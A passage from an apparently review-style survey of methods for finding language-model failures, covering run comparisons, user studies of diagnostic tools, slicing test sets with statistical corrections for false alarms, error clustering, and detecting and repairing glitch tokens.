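These gains are weaker evidence than they look because both users tested their prompts on the questions they had just analysed. The first gain is about 15 extra correct answers out of 530, and the fever pattern explains eight of them. The rest may come from a general benefit of worked examples or from random variation between runs. Rerunning the test with unrelated medical examples in the prompt would help separate these two explanations.

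The error types describe the chain of concepts, which is itself an output, and the model may have reached its answer some other way. If the graph lacks a valid medical link, the software will wrongly report a relation error when the model uses that link.

### Comparing how models write code

*Token Signatures of Code* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) deals with differences that need not be errors. Ten models wrote Python programs for 22 machine-learning tasks. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per task in each of two runs, or 440,000 in all. The paper's tool, CLIC, counts the 500 most frequent words in the programs from two runs. It then trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those counts, to predict which run a program came from. An accuracy of 50% means the tree cannot distinguish the runs.

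To see whether a difference rests on one word or many, CLIC removes the most useful word, retrains the tree and repeats. It adds up how far accuracy stays from chance:

robustness = Σ |accuracy(s) − 0.5|

where accuracy(s) is the accuracy after s removals. Two runs of GPT-4o score 1.11, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 score 192.49. The repeated run is a useful control, because it shows how much difference to expect when nothing has changed.

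The word that best separates GPT-4o from GPT-5.2 is "exist_ok", which appears in 20 of 22,000 GPT-4o programs and 21,922 GPT-5.2 programs. Clicking on the word shows the code, where it is part of a command that creates a folder unless the folder already exists. Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-5.2 more often makes sure a folder exists before writing files. They searched for commands that create folders and found them in 25 of GPT-4o's programs and 21,922 of GPT-5.2's.

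The same method can check a fix for side effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used "print", which displays messages on the screen, about 22 times per program. Adding an instruction to keep output minimal sharply reduced this number, but the programs were still easy to tell from the earlier ones even without counting "print". Robustness was 106.3, compared with 1.0 for two runs with the original prompt. Some of the other changes may be by-products, since a program with fewer messages needs less code to prepare them. CLIC only counts words, so it cannot show whether the programs got better or worse.

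### Do the tools help people?

Only one of these six projects compared people using its interface with people using something simpler.

| Tool | Who used it in the evaluation | Comparison for users | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Its developers, in three case studies | None | Examples of findings |
| LLM Comparator | 6 people observed and 26 surveyed, all at Google | None | 20 of 24 said it helped them tell two models apart |
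| Gero and colleagues' interface | 24 graduate students, plus eight case studies | Plain list of answers | No clear gain with 9 answers; more differences listed with 50 |
| NeMo-Inspector | Its developers, in two case studies | None | Higher benchmark accuracy after repairs |
| VeriLLMed | 2 experts who helped design it and 6 who did not | None | Higher accuracy on the questions analysed; favourable interviews |
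| CLIC | 3 experts who helped design it; 35 people surveyed after a seminar | None | Mostly favourable opinions |

In the controlled study, each student did two tasks with both interfaces. In one task, they chose and edited one of nine draft emails, and they did equally well with either interface. In the other, they had up to ten minutes to list differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4, and they listed significantly more with the new interface. They also worked longer with it, an average of 9.7 minutes compared with 8.8, and Gero and colleagues suggest that it may have helped partly by keeping people engaged. The result is good evidence that the layout helps people notice more in 50 answers, but weaker evidence that it helps with debugging, because the students were scored on how many differences they listed and didn't have to find a fault or its cause.

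The interviews and developers' case studies show that the tools can lead someone to a plausible finding and that most people who try them like them. These studies cannot show whether the same people would have missed the finding with a spreadsheet, or how often the tools lead people to pursue patterns that are not there. Developers also tend to choose cases that worked. Use at Google is slightly better evidence that the tools are useful, since engineers there had real work to do. LLM Comparator had more than 1,000 users in its first five months, though only about 280 analysed three or more experiments.

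The sessions at Google are most useful for learning how people form hypotheses. Two of the six participants began by reading answers closely. Three searched for bad model habits they already knew about, such as needless apologies. Some also went from the charts to individual answers. One of them noticed a category with an unusually high win rate, examined a group of reasons about conciseness, and found several irrelevant answers of one or two words. In the survey, 18 of 26 users said they often spent time reading individual answers, while only 12 were satisfied with the features for searching for patterns.

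Beekman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, studied failure diagnosis with eight practitioners and a prototype toolkit. All eight ran a general evaluation to get a baseline before looking deeper. They checked examples, metrics and evidence from inside the model against one another, and tested hypotheses mostly by comparing runs.

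Three problems that more charts would not solve limited their progress. They had too little guidance on what a method's output meant and what to do about it. The toolkit poorly supported refining and rerunning tests, and platform limits they could not see interrupted their work.

Findings are also difficult to pass on to other people. Earlier researchers grouped test items by their embeddings, described the groups on which a model often fails, and taught users these descriptions so that they would trust the model less on such items. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) reports that this approach has not fully succeeded.

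## Splitting a test set into slices

Suppose a model answers 9,800 test questions with 90% accuracy and another 200, all about time zones, with 60%. It gets 8,940 of the 10,000 right, or 89.4%. The weak slice lowers the total by only 0.6 points, because

loss = share of the test × gap in accuracy = 2% × 30 points = 0.6 points

Suppose a model usually answers 90% of questions correctly, but a 10,000-question test includes 200 questions about time zones and it gets only 120 of them right. The 60 extra errors lower its overall accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Two equally good models that each answered a different random sample of 10,000 questions would differ by at least that much about one time in six. The problem is obvious within the slice, where the model would get about 180 questions right at its usual accuracy and would almost never get as few as 120 by chance. To see this, the developer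 has to group those 200 questions together, but usually nobody has labelled them as questions about time zones.

A model's accuracy on MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, can differ by more than 25 percentage points between types of problem. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini solves 75.1% of the problems on combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometry. *Skywork-Math* (2024) splits the results of several small models by MATH's seven subjects. One version of DeepSeekMath-7B scores 69.9% in algebra and 25.0% in intermediate algebra.

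A low score is not necessarily a sign of a fault. *Skywork-Math* covers ten combinations of model and training set, and in all ten the two lowest scores are in intermediate algebra and precalculus. Those subjects are probably just harder. It is often more informative to compare two models on the same slice. With the same amount of added training data, DeepSeekMath-7B beats Mistral-7B in five subjects but trails it by 1.7 points in geometry and 2.5 in prealgebra. Prealgebra is DeepSeekMath's second-best subject, so a developer who looked only for low scores would never check it. (Gaps this small may well be chance.)

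### Slices from existing labels

The simplest slices use labels that came with the data, such as the subject or language of a question. OpenAI's split of ChatGPT's traffic by personality setting used such a label. Developers can add other labels with a few lines of code, such as a question's length or whether a program uses a certain library. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) counted how often each slicing criterion appeared in the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site where developers share evaluations. Of the 282 appearances, all but three relied on existing labels, simple calculations or searches for patterns in the text. The other three used machine learning to sort texts by topic. But developers often suspect a problem that no such label records, such as a model doing badly when a translation is too literal.

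Some errors appear only when two conditions hold at once. A model might do well on long questions and on Turkish ones, yet fail on long questions in Turkish. Software can search combinations of labels for these cases. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) cites Slice Finder and SliceLine as work on data with labels like these, where a condition such as "nationality = Peruvian" defines a slice.

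The number of slices grows quickly as labels are combined. With ten labels that each take five values, there are 50 slices defined by one label, 1,125 defined by two and 15,000 defined by three. In a test set of 10,000 questions, a slice defined by three labels contains 80 questions on average.

### False alarms and how to correct for them

Suppose a model is equally good on 1,000 slices. If the developer tests each slice at the 5% level, about 50 will look weak by chance. The 16,175 combinations above would yield about 800 false alarms. Because the combinations overlap, a few questions that the model happens to get wrong can make many slices look weak at once, and the developer may mistake this for independent signs of the same fault.

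Sorting the slices by accuracy and reading from the bottom still turns up slices that scored badly by chance, because the smallest slices tend to have the most extreme scores. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 1,000 ten-question slices, about 13 of them will score 60% or lower by chance. They will appear near the time-zone slice on the list, although only the time-zone slice is really weak.

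The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so a developer with 1,000 slices flags only those with a p-value below 0.00005. The p-value is the probability of a score as low as the slice's, or lower, if the slice were no weaker than the rest. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The time-zone slice is still easily flagged, but smaller gaps become harder to detect. Suppose a slice has 80% accuracy and the rest of the test has 90%. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, a single one-sided test needs about 70 questions from the slice, or about 230 after correction for 1,000 tests.

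The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The developer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p(k) ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

where p(k) is the k-th smallest. The developer then flags that slice and every slice above it on the list. With 1,000 slices, the 40th smallest p-value has to be at most 0.002. Under fairly general conditions, false alarms then make up no more than 5% of the flagged slices on average. This suits a developer who is going to read examples from every flagged slice anyway and can afford to waste a little time.

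Both methods require an accurate count of the tests. Someone who scans 300 bars in a chart and tests the three lowest has in effect done 300 tests. If an algorithm used the errors to draw a slice's boundaries, the slice's p-value is meaningless, because the algorithm was designed to group wrong answers together.

A simpler solution is to test on fresh data. The developer sets half of the questions aside, searches the other half for suspicious slices in any way they like, then tests only those slices on the half they set aside. If the search produces 50 false alarms, two or three will still look weak at the 5% level. With a correction for 50 tests, there is at most a 5% chance that any will. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of how weak a slice is, because its score in the first half is low partly by chance. The drawback is that each slice has only half as many questions at each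 stage.

Even a confirmed slice does not reveal the cause. If the answer key is wrong about time zones, both halves will contain the mistake.

### A tree of skills

Labels such as "algebra" can be too broad to identify a weakness, and a narrow label may cover too few questions to test. EvalTree sorts a benchmark at every level of detail:

1. A language model reads each question and describes the skill it requires, without mentioning the question's specific content.
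2. The software computes an embedding of each description.
3. Starting with the whole benchmark, the software divides the questions into clusters of similar skills, then divides each cluster again, until each question is on its own. At each split it tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one that separates the questions best.
4. Working upwards from the single questions, a language model names each group by summarising the names of its subgroups.

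The software then starts at the top of the tree and tests whether the model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a threshold the user chooses. It reports a group as a weakness only if every sufficiently large subgroup directly beneath it is also below the threshold. For example, if a model does badly in algebra as a whole but well in basic arithmetic, the software continues down the tree to narrower groups such as abstract algebra.

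Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of tests, but suggest accounting for it when choosing the threshold. A lower threshold reduces false alarms, but the user cannot tell how many remain. Their check on held-out questions is a better safeguard. They built trees from one part of a benchmark and sorted the held-out questions into them. Accuracy on the held-out questions that landed in weak groups was generally below the threshold, as expected.

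EvalTree also trained Llama 3.1 8B on new problems that a language model wrote about the skills flagged as weak. The trained model's accuracy on held-out MATH problems rose 2.5 times as much as it did with the same number of problems written from a general description of the benchmark. This is good evidence that the descriptions of weaknesses are useful, but weaker evidence that the training repaired those weaknesses, because the gain is in overall accuracy and some of it may come from other kinds of problem.

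In another case, the weak slice revealed a fault in the test. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare two answers. On prompts that EvalTree grouped under inclusive and ethical communication, two small models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Zeng and colleagues read the prompts and found many toxic requests, for which voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. A developer who relied on this ranking might have trained GPT-4 to comply with such requests more often.

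### Clustering examples by error

EvalTree groups questions by skill and only then looks at the model's score. Domino uses the errors to form the groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues designed it for images and medical recordings, in three steps:

1. **Embed.** A network that has learned from pairs of images and captions computes embeddings for both images and phrases, so that an image of a bird and the words "a bird" have similar ones.
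2. **Slice.** A clustering algorithm groups images that are similar in content and on which the model makes the same kind of prediction.
3. **Describe.** The software averages the embeddings in a slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class and picks the phrase closest to what is left.

In the second step, the algorithm scores how well an image fits slice j by multiplying three probabilities:

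fit = P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

Here z is the image's embedding, y its correct label and ŷ the model's prediction. If γ is zero, the algorithm groups images only by content. A larger γ gives errors more weight. For example, a model that detects birds might often report one in a picture of empty sky. Grouping by content alone could put all the pictures of sky together, whether or not they contain a bird. With a larger γ, the pictures of empty sky in which the model reported a bird form a separate slice. If γ is too large, the slice fills up with false alarms from unrelated pictures.

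To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues assembled 1,235 cases in which they knew the weak slice beforehand. In each case, the slice was weak because its examples were rare in training, many of its labels were wrong, or the model could rely on a misleading clue. The chest drain, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, is a real example of such a clue. Models that have learned to rely on it miss collapsed lungs in patients who do not have a drain yet.

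In tests where every case had a weakness to find, Domino recovered 36% of the known slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On natural images, the phrase it ranked first for a slice was the correct name or a synonym in 35% of cases. The clustering step did not always help. On natural images with misleading clues, a much simpler method that groups examples only by their correct label and the model's prediction did better.

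### What ProbeLLM's clusters add

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) clusters the errors of language models. The software starts from benchmark questions and has another language model write new ones, using web search and Python to establish the correct answers. Some new questions cover unfamiliar topics, while others are variations on a question already in the search. The search favours areas where it has found many errors but still tries less explored ones.

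For each wrong answer, a language model describes what went wrong, and the software embeds the question and the description together, because embeddings of the questions alone would mostly group errors by topic. The software then clusters the embeddings and leaves out errors that don't fit any cluster. A language model names each cluster after reading a few typical errors and a few from the cluster's edge. Each error from the edge is paired with the most similar question that the model being tested answered correctly.

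Across 12 models, the number of clusters correlates strongly with the error rate (r = 0.864). Huang and colleagues infer that models with more errors fail in more diverse ways, and that the cluster count is a meaningful measure of this diversity. But each model answered 500 questions, so the weaker models gave the algorithm more errors to cluster. The table shows the four models with reported cluster sizes. The error totals are calculated from the models' error rates, and the last column is the number of clusters multiplied by their average size.

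| Model | Errors in 500 questions | Clusters | Average cluster size | Errors in clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 209 | 10 | 10.8 | 108 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 293 | 11 | 13.6 | 149 |
| Ministral 14B | 325 | 18 | 10.6 | 191 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 400 | 19 | 12.6 | 239 |

Clusters contain between 11 and 14 errors on average, regardless of the total number of errors. If the algorithm tends to cut errors into groups of about a dozen, a model with twice as many errors will have about twice as many clusters, even if its errors are no more varied. Clustering a random sample of 200 errors from each model would be a fairer comparison. The number of clusters also seems to depend on the source of the questions. GPT-5.2 had 5 clusters and a 29% error rate in one experiment, and 10 clusters and a 32% error rate in another, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions.

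The cluster count therefore adds little information beyond the error rate, but the clusters may still be useful. The pairs of similar questions, one answered wrongly and one correctly, help to show where a weakness stops, which a list of errors cannot do. Human raters also found the descriptions faithful to the clusters, specific and useful. Some clusters, though, look more like topics than ways of failing. For example, one of GPT-5.2's clusters is about hyperfine splitting, a detail of a specialised kind of spectroscopy. A cluster also does not give the error rate for the condition in its description, because the search was designed to find errors. Measuring that rate would require writing new questions that fit the description and counting how many the model gets wrong.

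### When a coherent slice misleads

Domino and similar tools produce a group of examples, and a person has to say what the group has in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people get this right. They used a model that detects objects in photographs, and showed slices of 20 photographs to 15 computer science students. Each slice came from Domino, a similar tool called PlaneSpot, or a random sample of the model's errors, and the students did not know which. For each slice they wrote a hypothesis, for example that the model does badly on broccoli on pizza.

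The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each hypothesis and measured the model's accuracy on those. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the object in general. Of the 180 hypotheses, 136 had enough matching photographs to check.

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
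| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The advantage was large and held when the researchers changed the 20-point threshold. Still, roughly a quarter of the hypotheses from Domino's slices were wrong, as were about half of those from PlaneSpot's.

The students had no easy way to tell which hypotheses were wrong. They marked how many of the 20 photographs fitted their description, but hypotheses that fitted most of the photographs were no more reliable. When at least 15 photographs fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all slices from the two tools. The students also disagreed with each other. Three students looked at each slice, and all three gave the same hypothesis for only 25% of the slices from the two tools. For 30%, they gave three different ones.

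Johnson and colleagues suggest that coherent slices can mislead because the tools select for errors. The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a tool shows a developer 20 questions that a language model got wrong, all involving percentages. The slice is coherent, but the test may contain 600 questions with percentages, and the model may answer 546 of them (91%) correctly. The tool has shown 20 of the 54 errors and none of the correct answers.

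This problem should carry over to language models, since it isn't specific to photographs. The percentages in the study and in Domino's test probably won't, because a person can take in 20 photographs at a glance, while 20 long answers take many minutes to read and the error may be in a single sentence. Domino's clustering also needs a correct label and a prediction from a fixed list of classes, so it suits multiple-choice tests but not essays or conversations. Readers may disagree even more often about text, because a question has a topic, a format, a length and a tone, any of which could be the shared condition.

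### Testing the complete slice

In response to the 2023 study, Yang and colleagues separate finding a hypothesis from testing it. A developer can use a discovery tool to form the hypothesis that the model is bad at percentages. To test it, the developer needs the complete slice. In the example, that is all 600 questions with percentages, including the ones the model got right.

Finding the items that belong in a slice can be difficult because their wording varies. In a set of hotel reviews, a search for "location" found only 6% of the comments about location. A longer list of terms, including "walk" and "far from", found 65%, but the researchers had to read much of the slice to compile it. Their tool, SemSlicer, uses a language model to check every item instead. The user enters a word or description, which the tool turns into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the text related to location?"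 A strong model answers the question for eight examples. A smaller, cheaper model then uses these examples to answer it for the whole dataset. For 6,000 online comments, this cost about $1.70 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices for which labels already existed. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of selected items that belong to the slice with the share of the slice's items that the tool selects. The average was 71.6%, where 100% is a perfect match, and the score for comments that mention men was only 29.8%. But some of the apparent mistakes may be gaps in the human labels. The researchers read 40 comments that, according to the labels, SemSlicer should not have included, and judged that 24 did belong.

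SemSlicer's slices were imperfect, but they were usually good enough to show where a model performed poorly. With slices based on the existing labels, accuracy was significantly below average on 7 of the 26, and it was also significantly below average on SemSlicer's versions of all 7. The one false alarm was the slice of comments about gay people in a hate-speech test. The model's accuracy was 70.6% on the comments with that label, slightly above average, but 63.8% on the comments that SemSlicer selected.

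Finding 7 out of 7 is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers tested each of the 26 slices at the 5% level, apparently without correction. Even if no slice truly differed, about one would look significantly different by chance. Two of the seven have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 and would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction. The result shows that SemSlicer's labels mostly lead to the same conclusions as the human labels, but not that all seven conclusions are right.

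Seeing the complete slice can also change the hypothesis. One researcher used SemSlicer to study whose moral judgements language models agree with, and asked it for texts about gender. Many of the results just contained words such as "she". The researcher realised that they were actually interested in power imbalance, so the team sliced the data again. In texts about power imbalance related to age, the model agreed most with millennials and much less with people over 40, a pattern that had not shown up in the data as a whole.

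Sometimes a developer has an example of an error but cannot yet describe the slice it belongs to. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-5 wrongly said that Montreal is further north than London and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Perhaps the model tends to place cold cities too far north. In their method, a person says whether a few errors belong to the same slice, and a small classifier learns from these answers. The person then labels the examples whose classification is least certain, since those labels should improve the classifier the most.

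They tried this on a set of online comments, using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as input. For the slice "disagree", one of several based on readers' reactions, the best classifier was right 85.8% of the time after 250 labels, or 2% of those available. That accuracy is hard to judge without knowing the size of the slice. If a fifth of the comments belonged to it, a classifier that always predicted "no" would be right 80% of the time. Slices about women or Christians were easier, needing only a few hundred labels, probably because the comments share obvious words. For "disagree" and "sad", some setups hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

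The experiment used the dataset's existing labels for all of these slices in place of a human's answers, so it shows that a few labels can be enough to find the rest of a slice that someone already has in mind. It is still unknown whether the method would have found the cold-city slice, or any other slice that nobody had defined.

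## Plotting every token and every activation to find outliers

Slicing needs test questions, but developers can also search the model itself by examining every token in its vocabulary or every activation it produces. They compute one number for each token or activation, plot all the numbers together, look for outliers and then test what those outliers do.

The test is essential because some tokens and activations, like some slices, will look extreme by chance. If a measurement of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary followed a bell curve, about 136 of them would lie more than three standard deviations from the average, even if the model handled every token perfectly.

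### Strange strings near the centre of the vocabulary

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found the best-known outliers by accident, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They were grouping GPT token embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters. To interpret each cluster, they looked up the token nearest to its centre. The same few odd strings kept turning up, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These strings rarely belonged to the clusters for which they were the nearest token to the centre.

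Many of them were among the tokens closest to the centre of the whole vocabulary, which probably explains the pattern. Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the members of a cluster can all be far from its centre. If they are about 10 units away, and the cluster's centre is 6 units from the centre of the vocabulary, then a token at the centre of the vocabulary is closer to the cluster's centre than any member is. The same token can be the nearest one to the centres of dozens of clusters, although it can belong to only one of them.

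Rumbelow and Watkins then asked ChatGPT to repeat the strings. It repeated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and stalled on most of the others. Next they asked an older GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. It repeated all but a few thousand, and a second round with ChatGPT reduced these to 374. About 241 of the 374 were fragments that seldom appear alone, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". The rest produced evasions, insults or nonsense. For example, the GPT-3 model sometimes answered "You are a banana" when asked to repeat "guiActiveUn".

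The post lists 141 candidates for what are now called glitch tokens, and the 50 tokens nearest to the centre in GPT-J, an open model that uses the same tokenizer. Of those 50, 37 are among the 141, and the other 13 are single bytes that do not display as text. The outliers were therefore an excellent place to start, but they made up only about a quarter of the 141 candidates, and finding the rest required testing the whole vocabulary.

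### Whether the pattern holds in other models

One reader of the post replied that the clustering was an artefact of how OpenAI trained GPT-2 and would not carry over to GPT-3. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score possible next tokens. A token that never occurs in the training text is never the correct next token, so every training step pushes its score down. Training pushes all such tokens in much the same way, so their embeddings end up close together.

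Many other models have separate matrices for reading and scoring. In these models, a token that never occurs gets no training signal in the reading matrix. Its embedding stays where it started or shrinks towards zero through weight decay, which makes weights slightly smaller during training. A plot of the reading matrix may still show outliers, but for a different reason and perhaps in a different place.

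The evidence partly supports the objection. GPT-J has separate matrices, and its strange tokens were near the centre anyway. The nearest 28 are all between 0.062 and 0.064 from it, as one would expect if weight decay had shrunk their embeddings to almost nothing. But Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, tested the k-means cluster nearest to the centre as a detector on eight models. It caught about 41% of the glitch tokens in both GPT-2 models, but only 10% to 22% in five of the other six.

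### Measuring how little training a token has had

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) starts from the likely cause. Developers usually build the tokenizer from one collection of text and then train the model on another. The tokenizer repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pieces into new tokens, so a username that appears thousands of times in the first collection gets a token of its own. If the second collection leaves out the pages containing that username, the model never learns what to do with the token. Merging also leaves fragments such as "TheNitrome", which rarely occurs without "Fan" after it.

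Their method has three steps.

1. **Check the tokenizer.** Software converts each token to text and back again. If a different token comes out, no ordinary input can ever produce the original. Land and Bartolo set these unreachable tokens aside, along with tokens that contain only part of a character.
2. **Rank the rest by an indicator.** For a model with separate matrices, the usual indicator is the length of the token's embedding in the reading matrix, where a short embedding suggests little training. For a model with one shared matrix, they average the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused and measure how far each token points away from that average:

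   u = average of E_i over the unused tokens

   distance of token i = 1 − (E_i · u) / (‖E_i‖ ‖u‖)

Here E_i is the embedding of token i. A distance near zero means the token's embedding points the same way as those of the unused tokens.
3. **The most suspicious 2% of tokens are tested** with repetitive prompts that make each token very easy to predict. A token counts as confirmed if the model still gives it a probability below 1%.

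Land and Bartolo could check the indicators against OLMo's training data because its developers publish it. The indicators correlated with how often each token occurred in the data, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. When Land and Bartolo ran the third step on all 49,575 eligible tokens, they confirmed 191 glitch tokens. Testing only the top 2%, or 993 tokens, would have found 175 of these and missed 8%.

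| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | 639 | 32 |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 151,646 | 2,968 | 2,047 |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
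| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |

The first four rows are good evidence that differences between the tokenizer's data and the model's training data contribute to the problem. GPT-2 and GPT-J share a tokenizer, but GPT-J's training data is probably less like the text the tokenizer came from, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens. GPT-NeoX and OLMo also share a tokenizer. GPT-NeoX was trained on the same dataset as the tokenizer and has 10 confirmed tokens, while OLMo was trained on different data and has 178. Data isn't the whole explanation, though, since Gemma 2B has four times as many as the larger Gemma model with the same vocabulary.

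The counts for Qwen and Gemma 2B are probably too low. Over 60% of the tokens tested in those models failed, so many more must lie just beyond the 2% cutoff.

The tokenizer check also found unreachable tokens, which no input can produce. Cohere's Command R models have over 1,400 of them for emoji. Google's Gemma models had some for HTML tags, and the Gemma team released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported them. Land and Bartolo also traced several long glitch tokens in StarCoder2, whose tokenizer data is public, to a single document that repeats a run-together "Lorem ipsum" to illustrate long variable names.

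### What counts as a glitch token

Li and colleagues define glitch tokens much more broadly. They ask the model to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters, and they call it a glitch token if the model fails any of these tasks. By this standard they found 7,895 glitch tokens across seven models, including "wurden", an ordinary German word that a Llama 2 model repeated as "werden". They also report that glitch tokens make up more than 2% of the text in three widely used chat datasets. Some of these tokens must therefore be common, and the failures on them probably come more from the models' weakness at spelling and counting than from a lack of training.

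Their detector, GlitchHunter, links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the resulting network into clusters and tests 5% of the tokens in each. It keeps the clusters that contain a glitch token and repeats the process until nothing changes. In their evaluation, 99% of the tokens it reported were glitch tokens, and it found 63% of all there were. (The comparison with random guessing is slightly unfair. A random half of the vocabulary should contain half of the glitch tokens, but they report 39%, which is what happens if the software can draw the same token twice.)

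Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, use a strict definition, under which a token must fail three differently worded requests to repeat it. Their method doesn't look for unusual embeddings. It looks for tokens that leave the model unsure what comes next when it tries to repeat them, as measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of each possible next token v. If the model is certain, H is zero. Computing H for every token would be slow, so the software starts from one token, estimates H for its 32 nearest neighbours, tests the eight with the highest estimates, and moves to the one with the highest actual value.

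Each method had 2,000 guesses on ten models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows results for three of the models and the average of all ten.

| Glitch tokens found in 2,000 guesses | Li and colleagues | Land and Bartolo | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Average of ten models | 83 | 886 | 980 |

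GlitchHunter does badly here partly because it targets a broader class of tokens. Land and Bartolo's indicator, a single number that takes seconds to compute, comes within 10% of the best average. With only 1,000 guesses, it beats the entropy search on Llama 3.1 by 664 to 568. But it misses many tokens in Llama 2, where most of the ones Wu and colleagues found have embeddings that do not stand out.

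### Glitch tokens in models from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's models since GPT-4o share one tokenizer of about 200,000 tokens. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, which uses the same tokens, so outsiders could plot their embeddings. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, found about 936 very short embeddings, but these belonged to reserved tokens and a few raw bytes. The longest embeddings included common English words such as "accordingly", but also phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites, which a developer who looked only for short embeddings would have missed.

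Finke asked GPT-5 to translate the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings, four times each. GPT-5 failed all four times on 19 of the 49 tokens listed and succeeded all four times on 18. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly. These results show that glitch tokens persisted in a leading 2025 model, and that people could find them in a closed model by studying an open one with the same vocabulary.

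*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) uses a different summary of the weights. It splits the scoring matrix of gpt-oss-120b into its main directions and uses them to score each token, without running the model. The scores picked out a Chinese glitch token that users had already reported widely, but finding one known token is weak evidence that the method would find new ones.

The most recent counts are in *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026), which tested every token in ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, and classed between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo typically found 0.1% to 1%, but *GlitchPatch* uses the broad three-task definition, so the difference doesn't show that models have got worse. In each model, 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens failed only at counting characters. *GlitchPatch* also cites user reports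 of similar trouble in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but these are a bug report and a forum post, not systematic tests.

### Repairing them from outside the model

Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", the maker of an icon library. Written as one word, it is a single glitch token, and the model describes a game about building forts. With a space in the middle, it becomes ordinary tokens, and the model answers correctly. This suggests that simply making the tokenizer split the word into smaller pieces could fix the error.

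Deleting the rule that merges a glitch token's pieces fixed 41% of the glitch tokens on Qwen3.8 but broke 6.5% of the normal ones. Because normal tokens are far more numerous, the share of failing tokens rose from 11.9% to 12.7%. For example, the tokenizer uses the glitch token "rastructure" to build the normal token "Infrastructure", so deleting the rule for the first also broke the second.

GlitchPatch replaces glitch tokens with smaller ones just before the text reaches the model, without changing the tokenizer. For each glitch token, it tries several ways of splitting the same text and keeps the one that works best on a set of test prompts. Across the ten models, this repaired 85% of the glitch tokens on prompts with different wording. Normal tokens didn't get worse, because GlitchPatch never replaces them.

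Those prompts still tested the same three skills as the ones used to choose the splits, so Tang and colleagues also had five of the models answer questions about things with glitchy names, copy glitchy strings and complete code that contained them. Average accuracy rose from 45% to 68%. This improvement on new tasks is good evidence that the repair worked, although the models still got about a third of them wrong.

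### What a two-dimensional map keeps and distorts

Li and colleagues present a map of Llama 2 7B's vocabulary as evidence that glitch tokens cluster. Each token is a dot on a plane, and dashed lines surround groups of glitch tokens. The map reduces each token's embedding from 4,096 numbers to two, so it loses most of the information.

The oldest method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the two directions in which the points are most spread out and plots the points along them. Like a shadow, the map can show two points closer together than they are, but never further apart. A visible gap is therefore real, but an apparent cluster may be several distant groups that overlap. The software also reports how much of the total spread the map retains. If the points were spread equally in 4,096 directions, any two would account for about 0.05% of it.

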